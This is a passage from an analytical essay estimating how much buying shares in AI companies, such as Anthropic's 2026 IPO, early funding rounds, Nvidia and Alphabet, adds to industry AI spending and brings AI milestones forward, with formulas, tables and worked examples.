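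Whether Anthropic sold extra shares to the banks also depended on demand. Banks that run an IPO typically sell more shares than the basic offering contains. If the price then falls below the offer price, they can buy the extra shares back on the exchange, and the company gets nothing for them. If the price stays above it, they use their option to buy the extra shares from the company. Anthropic's banks used the whole option, which brought the company another $12.2 billion. People who bought on the exchange on the first day therefore helped very slightly to bring Anthropic money, although none of their own money went to the company. The price was so far above $83 that any small buyer is very unlikely to have affected whether the banks used the option.

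Anthropic can also use more cash. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to an amended filing cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic will make these payments over many years and cover part of them from revenue, but the $131 billion it already had was only about 15% of the total.

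More cash could also get Anthropic more computing per dollar. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones for the same amount of computing. Suppliers would probably rather sign a long contract with a company that has $248 billion than with one that has $131 billion. Overall, the IPO money is unlikely to have raised spending much in 2026, but Anthropic will probably spend most of it within several years.

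### A value of r for the IPO

Each side is right about a different quantity. Investors as a group determined how much Anthropic raised, but a single buyer needs to know how much that amount would have changed if she had not bought shares.

A simple estimate spreads the extra $20.3 billion evenly across the $81.3 billion of shares sold. That gives 25 cents of additional money per dollar, or an r of 0.75. Inflated orders don't distort this figure, because it is based on the shares people bought rather than the shares they ordered.

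A second estimate uses the price multiplier, M. If M is 1, each extra dollar of demand adds a dollar to the value of the company, which was $1.5 trillion at the offer price. The basic offering was about 5.4% of the company, so if the number of shares were fixed, Anthropic would raise another 5.4 cents for each dollar of added demand. But Anthropic also sold more shares as demand grew. Between the middle of the price range and the final terms, the share price rose by 12% and the amount of money raised grew by 33%, or 2.7 times as much. If Anthropic responded to one more buyer in the same proportion, it would raise about 15 cents per dollar of added demand instead of 5.4, and r would be 0.85.

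Both estimates treat the whole increase as a response to demand, but some of it was probably planned. The Straits Times notes that companies sometimes set cautious terms at first because they expect strong orders to push the final figure up. Anthropic's original target valuation of about $1.4 trillion was lower than some investors had expected. If half the increase would have happened anyway, the simple estimate of r rises from 0.75 to about 0.88.

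An r of 0.9 is a reasonable central value for a buyer in this IPO, with a range from 0.75 to nearly 1. For $1,000 of shares and an f of 0.98, the additional money is then:

| r | Additional money for Anthropic |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | $245 |
| 0.9 | $98 |
| 0.99 | $10 |

These estimates are averages, as with small trades on an exchange, and a $1,000 order will nearly always change nothing. They already include the buyer's effect on the offer price, so when she adds the effect through the share price, she should count only what a higher price does after the IPO. Otherwise, she will count part of the effect twice.

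Some people got into the IPO by paying another investor a fee to take over part of their allocation. That investor had already secured the shares, so r was 1 for the person who took them over, unless the investor had ordered more shares expecting to pass some on.

### The $26 billion private placement

Seven technology companies bought another 313 million shares at the same $83. Anthropic had announced the $26 billion total before it set the price, so the higher price meant it sold fewer shares but didn't raise more cash.

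Almost half of this money replaced financing that the same companies had already promised. Zinner explains that Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if certain conditions were met, and that its $10 billion purchase reduced this commitment to $10 billion. AMD, a chipmaker, had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips. The $2.5 billion it paid in November counts towards that. The remaining $13.5 billion came from Nvidia, which had agreed to buy about $10 billion of shares, and four other investors.

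For Google and AMD, r isn't quite the right tool, because their purchases replaced $12.5 billion of their own conditional promises with cash. If there was a 90% chance that Anthropic would have drawn Google's $10 billion within two years anyway, Google's purchase added $1 billion on average and brought the other $9 billion forward by up to two years. Adding the full $26 billion to the financing Anthropic had previously disclosed would count $12.5 billion twice.

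More of the money from Nvidia's purchase seems to be additional, but Anthropic could probably have replaced most of it too. Anthropic had just added about $20 billion to its public offering and still sold all the shares at a price above the top of its range. To raise another $10 billion, it would have had to sell about 120 million more shares. Investors might have wanted a slightly lower price for those, which would also have reduced what Anthropic received for all the others.

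### Early rounds

Anthropic's first funding rounds were far smaller than its IPO. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) puts the first, in May 2021, at $124.6 million. The second, in April 2022, raised at most $981.5 million, assuming Anthropic sold every share it had authorised. FTX's $500 million was therefore at least half of that round. If FTX had dropped out, Anthropic would have had to replace half of the money, whereas losing any one fund in the IPO would have made little difference.

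The prices also suggest that investors weren't competing very hard at the time.

| Round | Closing date | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| Series A | May 2021 | $2.57 |
| Series B | April 2022 | $11.23 |
| Series C | March 2023 | $11.23 |
| Series D | January 2024 | $30.00 for most shares |

Investors in 2023 paid no more than FTX had paid eleven months earlier, even though ChatGPT had made AI famous in between. Technology shares in general had fallen over the same period, so this is only modest evidence of weak demand for Anthropic in particular. The situation was very different in 2026, when Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic 2026) and sold shares in November at a valuation more than 50% higher.

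A short list of investors doesn't prove that nobody else was interested. Anthropic's founders had come from senior jobs at OpenAI and may have turned down ordinary venture funds in favour of people who shared their concerns. There is no record of any rejected offers, so r for the first round could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. A value of 0.5 is little better than a guess, but it illustrates how much r depends on the funding stage.

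| | $10 million in the first round | $10 million in the IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed r | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Additional money | About $5 million | About $1 million |
| Additional money as a part of what Anthropic raised | 4% | 0.001% |

The results in the first row differ by a factor of five, and this is the difference the formula uses. As the last row illustrates, losing one investor can threaten a young company's survival. If Anthropic had raised too little in 2021 to train a competitive model, it might have had no later rounds. A buyer in an early round should therefore treat the formula's answer as a low estimate, unless she is confident that others would have replaced her.

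### Do careful investors displace careless ones?

Some people who worry about AI see a high r as a reason to invest. If a company will raise the same amount anyway, they argue, it's better for the money to come from people who care about safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first funding round, is the best-known investor to argue this. He has described his stakes in AI companies as a way to displace investors who care less about the dangers and to have a voice inside the companies. By 2023 he publicly doubted that the strategy had worked.

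Each dollar invested either displaces a dollar from other people or adds a dollar to the company's funding. If r is 0.8, a $10 million investment displaces $8 million and adds $2 million. An early backer who defends her investment by saying that others would have funded the company anyway can't also take credit for the company's existence. If she was indispensable, she displaced nobody and her money funded whatever AI progress followed.

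The main objection is that a company can take money from both careless and careful investors. If a start-up planning to raise $100 million gets offers of $100 million from careless investors and $20 million from a careful one, it can raise $120 million. AI developers are especially likely to do this because they can nearly always use more computing power. The growth of Anthropic's offering shows that the size of a sale can change within days.

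Displaced investors can also invest later. Anthropic held funding rounds in February and May 2026 and its IPO in November, so someone who missed one sale could try the next within months. Anyone who missed the IPO could buy shares on the exchange the same week. The careless investor may still get his shares at a slightly higher price, or put his money into another AI developer.

Displacing a careless buyer achieves little if shareholders have no say. According to Zinner, the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, so they can outvote everyone who bought in the IPO. That vote fills only three of the seven board seats, and a trust chooses the other four directors. The seven companies in the private placement received shares with no general vote. A careful buyer in the IPO could direct her profits to charity, which a careless one might not do, but she gained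 almost no influence over how Anthropic develops AI.

Tallinn was in a better position to influence the company in 2021, since a founder with few backers has more reason to listen to each of them. But r is also most likely to be low when a company has few backers, so an investor tends to have the most influence in the rounds where her money adds the most.

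## Adding the effects of a funding round on other investors and rivals

The direct path includes only the money a company gets from an investor, but a funding round can also change what others do. Later investors, lenders, suppliers and job applicants may trust a company more once a respected investor has set a price for its shares. Rival companies may spend more to keep up, or they may lose money, chips and staff to the company that raised the funds. An estimate based only on the direct path could therefore be too low or too high.

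### Whether a good backer attracts more money

A lead investor usually negotiates the price of a funding round, and the other investors accept it. Start-ups with well-known lead investors tend to raise more money later, but this is partly because good investors choose promising companies. To measure the effect of the backing itself, researchers have to compare similar companies that did and didn't get it.

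*The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* (Kerr, Lerner and Schoar, 2010) uses the records of two American groups of angel investors, wealthy individuals who put their own money into young companies. The larger group, Tech Coast Angels, recorded how many of its members were interested in each start-up. It funded 17% of the start-ups that interested 15–19 members, but 38% of those that interested 20–24. A start-up that interested 18 members is probably about as good as one that interested 22, so the paper compares start-ups on either side of 20.

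Among all the start-ups that approached the angels, the funded ones were more likely to survive at least four years, grew faster and raised more money from outsiders. Among those near the threshold, the funded start-ups still had better survival and growth, but angel funding had no detectable effect on whether a start-up raised more money later. Only about 200 of Tech Coast's roughly 2,500 start-ups were close enough to the threshold to compare, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The angels also gave advice and introductions, which may explain some of the better survival.

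An experiment with investors suggests the same. For *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws randomly varied the information in nearly 17,000 emails to 4,500 investors on AngelList, a website where start-ups look for funding. Investors responded strongly to information about the founders. On average they didn't respond to information about existing lead investors, though the least experienced ones did.

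Job applicants seem to care more about who has invested in a start-up. In early 2020, AngelList's recruitment site randomly showed some users a badge on start-ups with a top investor, such as "Same Investor as Facebook". *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?* (Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) found that users were 67% more likely to apply to a start-up when they saw the badge than when the same start-up appeared without it. Strong and weak candidates responded about equally, and the effect was larger for early-stage start-ups. A different badge, for start-ups that had recently raised money, had no effect.

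So an investor's name can help a start-up recruit, even though news of new funding doesn't. A donor engineers have never heard of wouldn't help in this way. One known for worrying about AI risk might attract staff who share her concern, but that is speculation. The study also counted applications rather than hires. And an engineer who joins one start-up isn't available to another.

### Resale prices as a signal

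In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Falling Out of Favor With Secondary Buyers* (Parmar, 2026) described about half a dozen institutions trying to sell roughly $600 million of OpenAI shares without finding a buyer. The claim came from one broker, Next Round Capital founder Ken Smythe. He said he had approached hundreds of institutional investors, and that his buyers had $2 billion ready to invest in Anthropic instead.

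"No buyers" probably means no buyers at the price the owners wanted. Next Round was receiving bids that valued OpenAI at about $765 billion, 10% below the $852 billion in its latest funding round. OpenAI had completed that $122 billion round the day before the report came out.

A company can raise a record sum while its existing shares are hard to sell. Parmar explains that existing investors often get the chance to buy more shares in a new round. They may accept to avoid annoying the founders, then sell some of their stake to someone else. The price in a funding round can therefore overstate how much investors want the shares. Banks' fees were also a sign of weak demand for OpenAI shares. Some banks offered them to wealthy clients without taking the usual cut of the profits, while Goldman Sachs still charged its normal cut on Anthropic shares.

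The discount didn't last, however.

| 2026 | Type of sale | OpenAI's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March | Funding round | $852 billion |
| April | Resale bids at one broker | $765 billion |
| July | Resales | $933 billion |
| November | First $11 billion of a new funding round | $1.25 trillion |

Business Insider's *OpenAI has seen a 'resurgence' of interest in secondary markets* links the recovery by July to new models and the success of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic still had 2.5 times as many interested buyers as OpenAI. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, covers the first part of the November round, which valued OpenAI at almost 1.5 times its March valuation.

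OpenAI had set out in September to raise $30 billion in that round at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, but by December it had lowered its target to $20 billion and was struggling to raise even that, according to a Financial Times report described in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). But by then investors had newer reasons for doubt. AI shares had fallen, OpenAI had made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter, and in September it had told investors that its annualised revenue was nearly $20 billion lower than the figure it had given a month earlier. The unsold shares in April seem more likely to have reflected investors' doubts than to have caused OpenAI's later problems.

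Suppose a donor had bought all $600 million of those shares. OpenAI would have received none of that money. If M is 1 and the effect lasted until November, the purchase would have raised the company's value by $600 million. A $20 billion round at a $1.25 trillion valuation sells 1.6% of the company, so selling the same number of new shares would have brought in about $10 million more. M × k already includes that $10 million. The donor should add something for the signal only if news of the unsold shares was itself discouraging investors, and OpenAI's higher valuation in November suggests that it didn't discourage many.

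### Microsoft's money and ChatGPT

Microsoft's funding of OpenAI is the best-documented case of an investment that might have set off a race. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Many of the documents about the funding became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies.

Microsoft was itself reacting to a rival, Google. In 2018 its executives were doubtful about OpenAI. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, couldn't tell what research it was doing, although Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, feared that it might "storm off to Amazon in a huff", TechCentral.ie reports. By June 2019 Scott was more worried about Google. In *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange from that month, he wrote that Microsoft had taken about six months just to train its own copy of BERT-large, a Google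 language model, and was years behind in the scale of its AI work. Nadella replied that this was why he wanted to do the deal.

Scott had dismissed the leading labs' efforts to outdo each other at games. He changed his mind when he saw how much computing infrastructure Google had built and how its language models were improving Search and Gmail. The public parts of the email don't mention Google's budget. If other companies react similarly, rivals respond mostly to what an investment allows a company to build, so a round that pays for nothing visible should have little effect on them.

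ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the first $3 billion could have helped pay for it, but the other $10 billion came too late unless OpenAI had been spending more because it expected the money. That is possible because, according to GeekWire, Microsoft was already preparing the investment in April 2022, when Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

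Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release and two weeks after Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Two weeks is very little time to prepare such a product, so Google was probably responding to ChatGPT's success rather than to the investment.

Microsoft's earlier money contributed to Google's response only to the extent that OpenAI couldn't have built ChatGPT without that money. Nadella testified that nobody else had been willing to fund OpenAI, but this testimony helped Microsoft's defence, and Scott's fear about Amazon suggests that OpenAI may have had another possible backer. By early 2023, Microsoft's money was probably much easier to replace. Microsoft was then aiming for a $92 billion return on its $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), and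 a prospect like that would have interested other investors too.

Suppose rivals spent an extra $10 billion because of ChatGPT, and there was a 30% chance that OpenAI couldn't have built it without Microsoft's $3 billion. Microsoft's money then caused an expected $3 billion of extra spending by rivals (30% of $10 billion), or $1 for each dollar it invested. If another lab would have released a similar chatbot a year later, rivals would have spent most of that $3 billion anyway, only later.

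### What rivals can lose

The same partnership is also evidence for the opposite view, that money for one AI company can slow down another. Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams. If those teams would otherwise have had the whole machine, the total computing for AI hardly changed.

A funding round that only moves computing power from one company to another can still speed up progress if the computing power goes to the company that uses it best. Scott described Microsoft's core deep-learning teams as very small and expected them to need time to learn to work at a larger scale. OpenAI could probably do more with the same machine, so progress could still have sped up.

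Experienced researchers are also scarce, so a developer that raises money to hire them mostly gets them from other developers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Nadella worried that he or members of his team might join Google or start a competing company, according to Redmondmag (2026). A developer may also buy chips that another company would have bought, at least until chipmakers can produce more. The other company might spend as much as before but get fewer chips, so its loss is best measured by the value, at the old prices, of the chips it no longer gets.

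Investors' attention can also be limited. In *Strategic Investment in Competitors*, Leccese (2025) studied venture capital firms that backed competing start-ups. The start-up that a firm backed later raised more money than start-ups that didn't share an investor with a competitor. The one it backed earlier tended to do worse, unless the firm made both investments in the same year. The later start-up's advantage may come partly from investors learning to choose better companies in an industry they already know.

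Anthropic's IPO may have drawn money away from OpenAI. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the IPO's "biggest loser". OpenAI had raised $11 billion of its $20 billion target before Anthropic's shares began trading, and was still looking for the remaining $9 billion in December. Anthropic raised about $117 billion from the IPO and the private placement together. If Anthropic's fundraising caused OpenAI's entire shortfall, OpenAI lost about 8 cents for each dollar Anthropic raised. Measured against OpenAI's original $30 billion target, the loss would be 16 cents.

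These figures probably overstate OpenAI's loss, because its own finances and the fall in AI shares also put investors off, and it may still raise the money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted in June that most institutions would in effect own all the big AI companies, which would limit the competition for their money. Stan reports that Altman claimed in the week of the IPO that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, though he had an obvious reason to say so while raising money.

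Anthropic's IPO may have affected OpenAI through its price as well as the cash it raised. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion investors had first expected, and that this made OpenAI's valuation harder to defend. An extra buyer in the IPO could therefore have hurt OpenAI by taking up a little of the money available for AI companies, but also helped it by pushing up the price investors used to judge what OpenAI was worth.

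| Effect | Larger when | Smaller when |
|---|---|---|
| Other investors and recruits trust the company more | The company is new and its backer is well known | The company already has public accounts and a market price |
| Rivals spend more to keep up | A new product threatens their business and they can get more chips | They are already building as fast as they can |
| Rivals lose chips, staff or funding | Supplies are tight and the companies want the same things | Suppliers have several years to expand |

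In the first year or so after a funding round, rivals' losses are likely to outweigh any extra spending they do in response, because the funded company can buy chips and hire people long before it has a new product. Rivals have more reason and more opportunity to spend extra once the product exists and suppliers have expanded, and their response could then outweigh their losses.

### Changing the estimate

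All this can go into the direct path with two changes:

Extra spending across the industry = (additional money + follow-on money) × (1 + rivals' response − rivals' loss)

Follow-on money is what the company later raises from others that it would not have raised without this investor. Rivals' response and rivals' loss are both measured per extra dollar the company gets. To keep the example simple, we assume all the money goes into AI, so the AI share, a, is 1.

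The table compares a $10 million investment by the lead investor in Anthropic's first round with a $10 million purchase in its IPO. It uses the earlier values of r, 0.5 and 0.9. The figures for follow-on money and rivals are assumptions.

| | Lead investor in the first round | Minor buyer in the IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Additional money | $5 million | $1 million |
| Follow-on money | $2 million | $0 |
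| Rivals' response per dollar | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| Rivals' loss per dollar | 10 cents | 50 cents |
| Extra spending across the industry | $7.7 million | $0.7 million |

Follow-on money multiplies the lead investor's additional money by 1.4. The research on start-ups gives little support for a much higher multiplier, and a sceptic could reasonably use 1, which would reduce her total to $5.5 million. The follow-on money she attracts also depends on who would have led the round without her. She adds no signal for other investors if someone equally respected would have led it at the same price, but if she replaced someone obscure, her name could attract more money even if her own $10 million added nothing.

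The minor buyer sends no signal because nobody notices one more order among nearly $500 billion in orders, and the banks and Anthropic set the price. Rivals' response per dollar is the same for both investors because rivals react to what the company builds and don't know whose money paid for which chips. Rivals lose more in 2026 because Anthropic had become one of the largest buyers of computing, while in 2021 it was too small to make much difference to anyone else's supply.

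The lead investor's total leaves out the small chance that Anthropic would have failed without her. Early money can plausibly save a company, since the angel-funded start-ups did survive more often. If the chance was 0.1%, her investment was responsible, on average, for $141 million of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by October 2026. If 95% of that $141 million would have gone to other AI developers instead, the industry gained about $7 million, roughly as much as everything else in her column. With a 1% chance, the gain would be $70 million. The same estimate for a start-up today would use the amount that start-up is likely to raise, which will nearly always be far less than $141 billion.

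For the minor buyer, these adjustments matter less than r. Lowering rivals' loss from 50 cents to zero would raise her total from $0.7 million to $1.2 million. But r in the IPO could plausibly be as low as 0.75, which would make her additional money about $2.5 million, or nearly 1, which would make it almost nothing. Unless she has good information about rivals, she can leave the multiplier at 1 and focus on estimating r.

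## Converting extra spending into time gained, with worked examples

The formula gives an answer in dollars, but people who worry about AI usually want to know how much sooner it will arrive. That depends on how large the extra spending is compared with everyone else's. The world will invest about $1 trillion in AI in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026).

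### Setting the AI share

The AI share, a, depends on how a company spends its next dollar, which may differ from how it spends its average dollar. Goldman Sachs counts all capital spending by the big American cloud companies above the 2022 level as AI spending, because its analysts think nearly all the growth since then went to AI. Alphabet's recent spending fits this. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the vast majority of it in the third quarter of 2026 went into technical infrastructure, with about 65% of that going to servers and networking and the rest to data centres. An a of 0.8 leaves some room for ordinary cloud computing and other projects.

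Much AI computing doesn't go into developing better models. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's computing that year went to research and training, and the rest to serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the other developers divided theirs the same way, no more than about a quarter of the world's AI computing went into developing leading models.

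Cutting *a* to a quarter for this reason means cutting the $1 trillion to a quarter too. If $1 billion of extra spending includes $250 million for developing leading models, and the world's $1 trillion includes $250 billion, the increase is 0.1% either way. The narrower definition matters only when a company spends a different share of its money on developing leading models than the rest of the industry does. A developer that spends half its money on research and training would add $500 million to the $250 billion, or 0.2%, so its effect would double. The examples below use the broad definition.

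### From dollars to days

Suppose a milestone in AI arrives when yearly AI spending reaches a certain level. If spending is always slightly higher than it would have been, it reaches every level slightly sooner. For a lasting fractional increase g:

Years gained = ln(1 + g) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

An extra $1 billion a year on top of $1 trillion makes g 0.001. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown 70% a year since GPT-4 came out, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, so the growth factor is 1.7 and its natural logarithm (ln) is 0.531. The gain is 0.001 ÷ 0.531, or 0.0019 years, which is about 0.7 days. The extra spending has to grow with the total to have this effect, from $1 billion this year to $1.7 billion next year and $2.9 billion the year after.

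The formula applies if progress follows the logarithm of spending, so that each doubling adds about the same amount. Some evidence supports this. METR, which tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that this length grows in proportion to computing on a logarithmic scale, so halving the growth rate of computing would halve the growth rate of task length. They tested part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose larger models use the same methods with more computing. A straight line explained about 91% of the variation, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

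Chips and algorithms are also improving. Chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year (roughly 1.7 for spending × 1.49 for performance per dollar). Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year. If these improvements would happen regardless of what investors did, the growth factor should include them, and extra money gains less time.

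| What improves regardless of spending | Yearly growth factor | Days gained from a lasting 0.1% increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 0.69 |
| Chips | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Chips and algorithms | 8.75 | 0.17 |

The middle row seems the best guide, because extra computing may also bring extra algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates to two innovations whose benefits increase with scale: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data.

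A rough check that doesn't use the growth of spending gives a similar answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many tests, and implies that 0.1% more training computing adds about 0.0065 points. The best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so a gain of 0.0065 points takes about 0.17 days. This matches the bottom row, which also leaves out any extra algorithmic progress.

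In another model, computing sets the pace of research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace. The formula still holds for a distant milestone, because the growth in computing that would happen anyway also has diminishing returns, and the two effects cancel. A milestone only a year away would gain about half as much time, because the extra computing would have less time to add up.

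The same percentage increase in spending gains more time when spending is growing more slowly. Fitzgerald thinks four big technology companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, up about 37% from the $720–740 billion they plan for 2026. At that growth rate, and with chips improving as before, a lasting 0.1% increase would gain about half a day instead of 0.4 days.

### One-off spending

A single purchase of shares doesn't produce extra spending that grows by 70% a year for ever. Suppose it leads to $1 billion of extra spending once, on chips that last about six years. When the computing power added each year grows by a factor of 2.5, the latest year's chips provide about 60% of all computing power in use, so the extra chips add 0.06% to the total at the end of the year. A milestone reached then arrives 0.24 days sooner. The extra chips still work in the following years, but they provide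 a much smaller share of the total, so the gain falls to about 0.1 days a year later and 0.04 days the year after that.

### When money can't buy more computing

Extra money speeds up AI only if it leads to more computing or research, and currently some of it just raises prices. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) found that rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old.

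Memory is the clearest example of how spending can rise without buying more computing. *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon raised its 2026 capital spending plan by about $20 billion and attributed the whole increase to memory prices. If so, Amazon will spend 10% more for the same amount of computing. *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (Evertiq, 2026) forecasts that memory will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Part of that increase comes from higher prices and part from buying more memory.

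In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (which joins the memory to the processor), but only about 12% of its advanced processor manufacturing. AI companies could therefore get more processors by outbidding other customers, such as PC makers, but getting more memory and packaging required new production capacity (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*).

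Very large data centres also take about two years to build. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald, and a higher share price wouldn't have sped up those deliveries. These limits weaken as suppliers expand, so an extra dollar probably has the least effect in its first year or two.

The LessWrong user ashl suggests in *Investing in light of AI risk* that investors could slow AI slightly by hoarding scarce materials such as gallium and germanium. These are mainly by-products of mining other metals, so supply can't easily grow. But a higher price would slow AI only if the materials were a noticeable part of a data centre's cost, and the post gives no figures for that.

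The examples use these values to convert one-off spending into time:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days gained per $1 billion if supply isn't limited | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Part of the money that buys additional computing | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Days gained per $1 billion | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

In the first row, the low value is for a milestone two years after the chips arrive, the middle value is for one year after, and the high value is for the end of the year of purchase. The high value also assumes that chips improve only because of spending. The percentages in the second row are assumptions. The middle result is 72 minutes per $1 billion.

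### Four buyers

The first buyer spends $10,000 on Nvidia shares on the exchange. The second, a foundation, spends $1 billion on existing Alphabet shares. The third spends $10,000 on new shares in an AI developer's popular IPO. The fourth puts $10 million into an early funding round with few other bidders. Cells with three numbers show low, middle and high values.

| Input | Nvidia | Alphabet | IPO | Early round |
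|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share paid to the company, f | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Replacement rate, r | Not needed | Not needed | 0.99, 0.9, 0.75 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 |
| Price multiplier, M | 0.3, 1, 2 | 0.3, 1, 2 | 0.3, 1, 2 | Not used |
| Investment response over five years, k, in cents | 0, 1, 6 | 0.5, 2.5, 6 | 0, 3, 10 | Not used |
| AI share, a | 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.7, 0.9, 1 | 0.8, 0.9, 1 |

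The ranges for M, r and k come mostly from the earlier sections. Nvidia's k and a, the IPO buyer's k, and all the early-round inputs are assumptions rather than figures from company accounts. The IPO company's k is lower than that of most companies that depend on selling shares, because it has just raised a lot of cash. A start-up has no daily share price, so the early-round estimate has no price path. Its high case multiplies the additional money by 1.4 to allow for other investors following the buyer.

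With middle values, the four calculations are:

- Nvidia: $10,000 × 0.8 × (1 × 0.01) = $80
- Alphabet: $1 billion × 0.8 × (1 × 0.025) = $20 million
- IPO: $10,000 × 0.9 × (0.98 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.03) = about $1,150
- Early round: $10 million × 0.9 × 0.5 = $4.5 million

Multiplying each result by the days gained per $1 billion gives the time.

| Buyer | Extra AI spending: low, middle, high | Time gained: low, middle, high |
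|---|---|---|
| $10,000 of Nvidia | $0, $80, $1,140 | 0, 0.3 milliseconds, 28 milliseconds |
| $1 billion of Alphabet | $0.9 million, $20 million, $114 million | 0.8 seconds, 1.4 minutes, 46 minutes |
| $10,000 in an IPO | $69, $1,150, $4,450 | 0.06 milliseconds, 5 milliseconds, 0.1 seconds |
| $10 million in an early round | $0.8 million, $4.5 million, $11.2 million | 0.7 seconds, 19 seconds, 4.5 minutes |

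The calculation assumes the company spends all the extra money in the first year. For the price path, where the company spends it over five years, this assumption roughly doubles the estimated gain for a milestone at the end of next year.

For the Nvidia buyer, k matters most. Varying k alone moves the extra AI spending she causes between $0 and $480, while varying M alone moves it between $24 and $160. Studying the stock market more closely wouldn't help her much, because she most needs to know whether Nvidia's managers respond to their share price at all.

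The foundation's result also depends most on k, ranging from $4 million to $48 million as k varies. It depends nearly as much on M, ranging from $6 million to $40 million. For comparison, Alphabet's capital spending was about $23 million an hour in the third quarter, based on Rijo's figures, so $20 million is less than an hour of that spending.

The foundation would have had more effect if it had bought new shares from Alphabet in June. *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reports that Alphabet earmarked the proceeds for AI capital spending. Two days after announcing its fundraising plan, the company enlarged it by $4.75 billion, according to *Alphabet Increases Record-Breaking Stock Offering to Feed AI Demand* (PYMNTS, 2026). If demand from the investors who bought roughly $45 billion of shares in June caused the whole increase, r was about 0.9.

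On that estimate, buying $1 billion of new shares adds about $80 million to AI spending directly and another $20 million through the share price. The total of about $100 million is five times what buying shares on the exchange adds. This may be too high, because Alphabet could have used the extra cash to borrow less instead of building more.

If only r changes, the IPO buyer's extra spending ranges from about $360 to $2,475. The early investor's result depends even more on r, ranging from $0.9 million to $7.2 million. Neither investor can observe r directly, but the early investor may be able to ask the founders who else has offered money and what they would do without hers.

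Each dollar invested adds about 45 cents to AI spending in the early-round purchase, 12 cents in the IPO, 2 cents in Alphabet and 0.8 cents in Nvidia. Converting this spending into time is often the largest source of uncertainty in the time gained, because the high value for the conversion is 28 times the low one. But the same conversion applies to all four purchases, so it hardly affects which one speeds AI up most.

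### Investing and giving the gains away

In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, a METR employee argued that any acceleration from buying AI shares is tiny compared with what an investor could achieve by donating the profits. The calculation went as follows:

1. Nvidia will probably spend $2 trillion on the AI buildout over the next couple of years, or perhaps $1 trillion if there is a pause in AI development. A pause would therefore prevent $1 trillion of spending.
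2. There is at least a 2.5% chance that METR contributes substantially to a pause if AI looks unacceptably dangerous, and its contribution would be 10%. Multiplying these by $1 trillion gives $2.5 billion.
3. If another $50 million doubled METR's effect, each donated dollar would prevent $50 of AI spending.
4. If someone invested $5 billion in Nvidia and half of it went straight into the buildout, that would add $2.5 billion of AI spending. A donation of $50 million, or 1% of the investment, would cancel this out.
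5. Nvidia has beaten the S&P 500 by about 500% over five years, which is 500 times the 1% needed.

The arithmetic is correct, and 500 is more than two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100), but some of the assumptions are much weaker.

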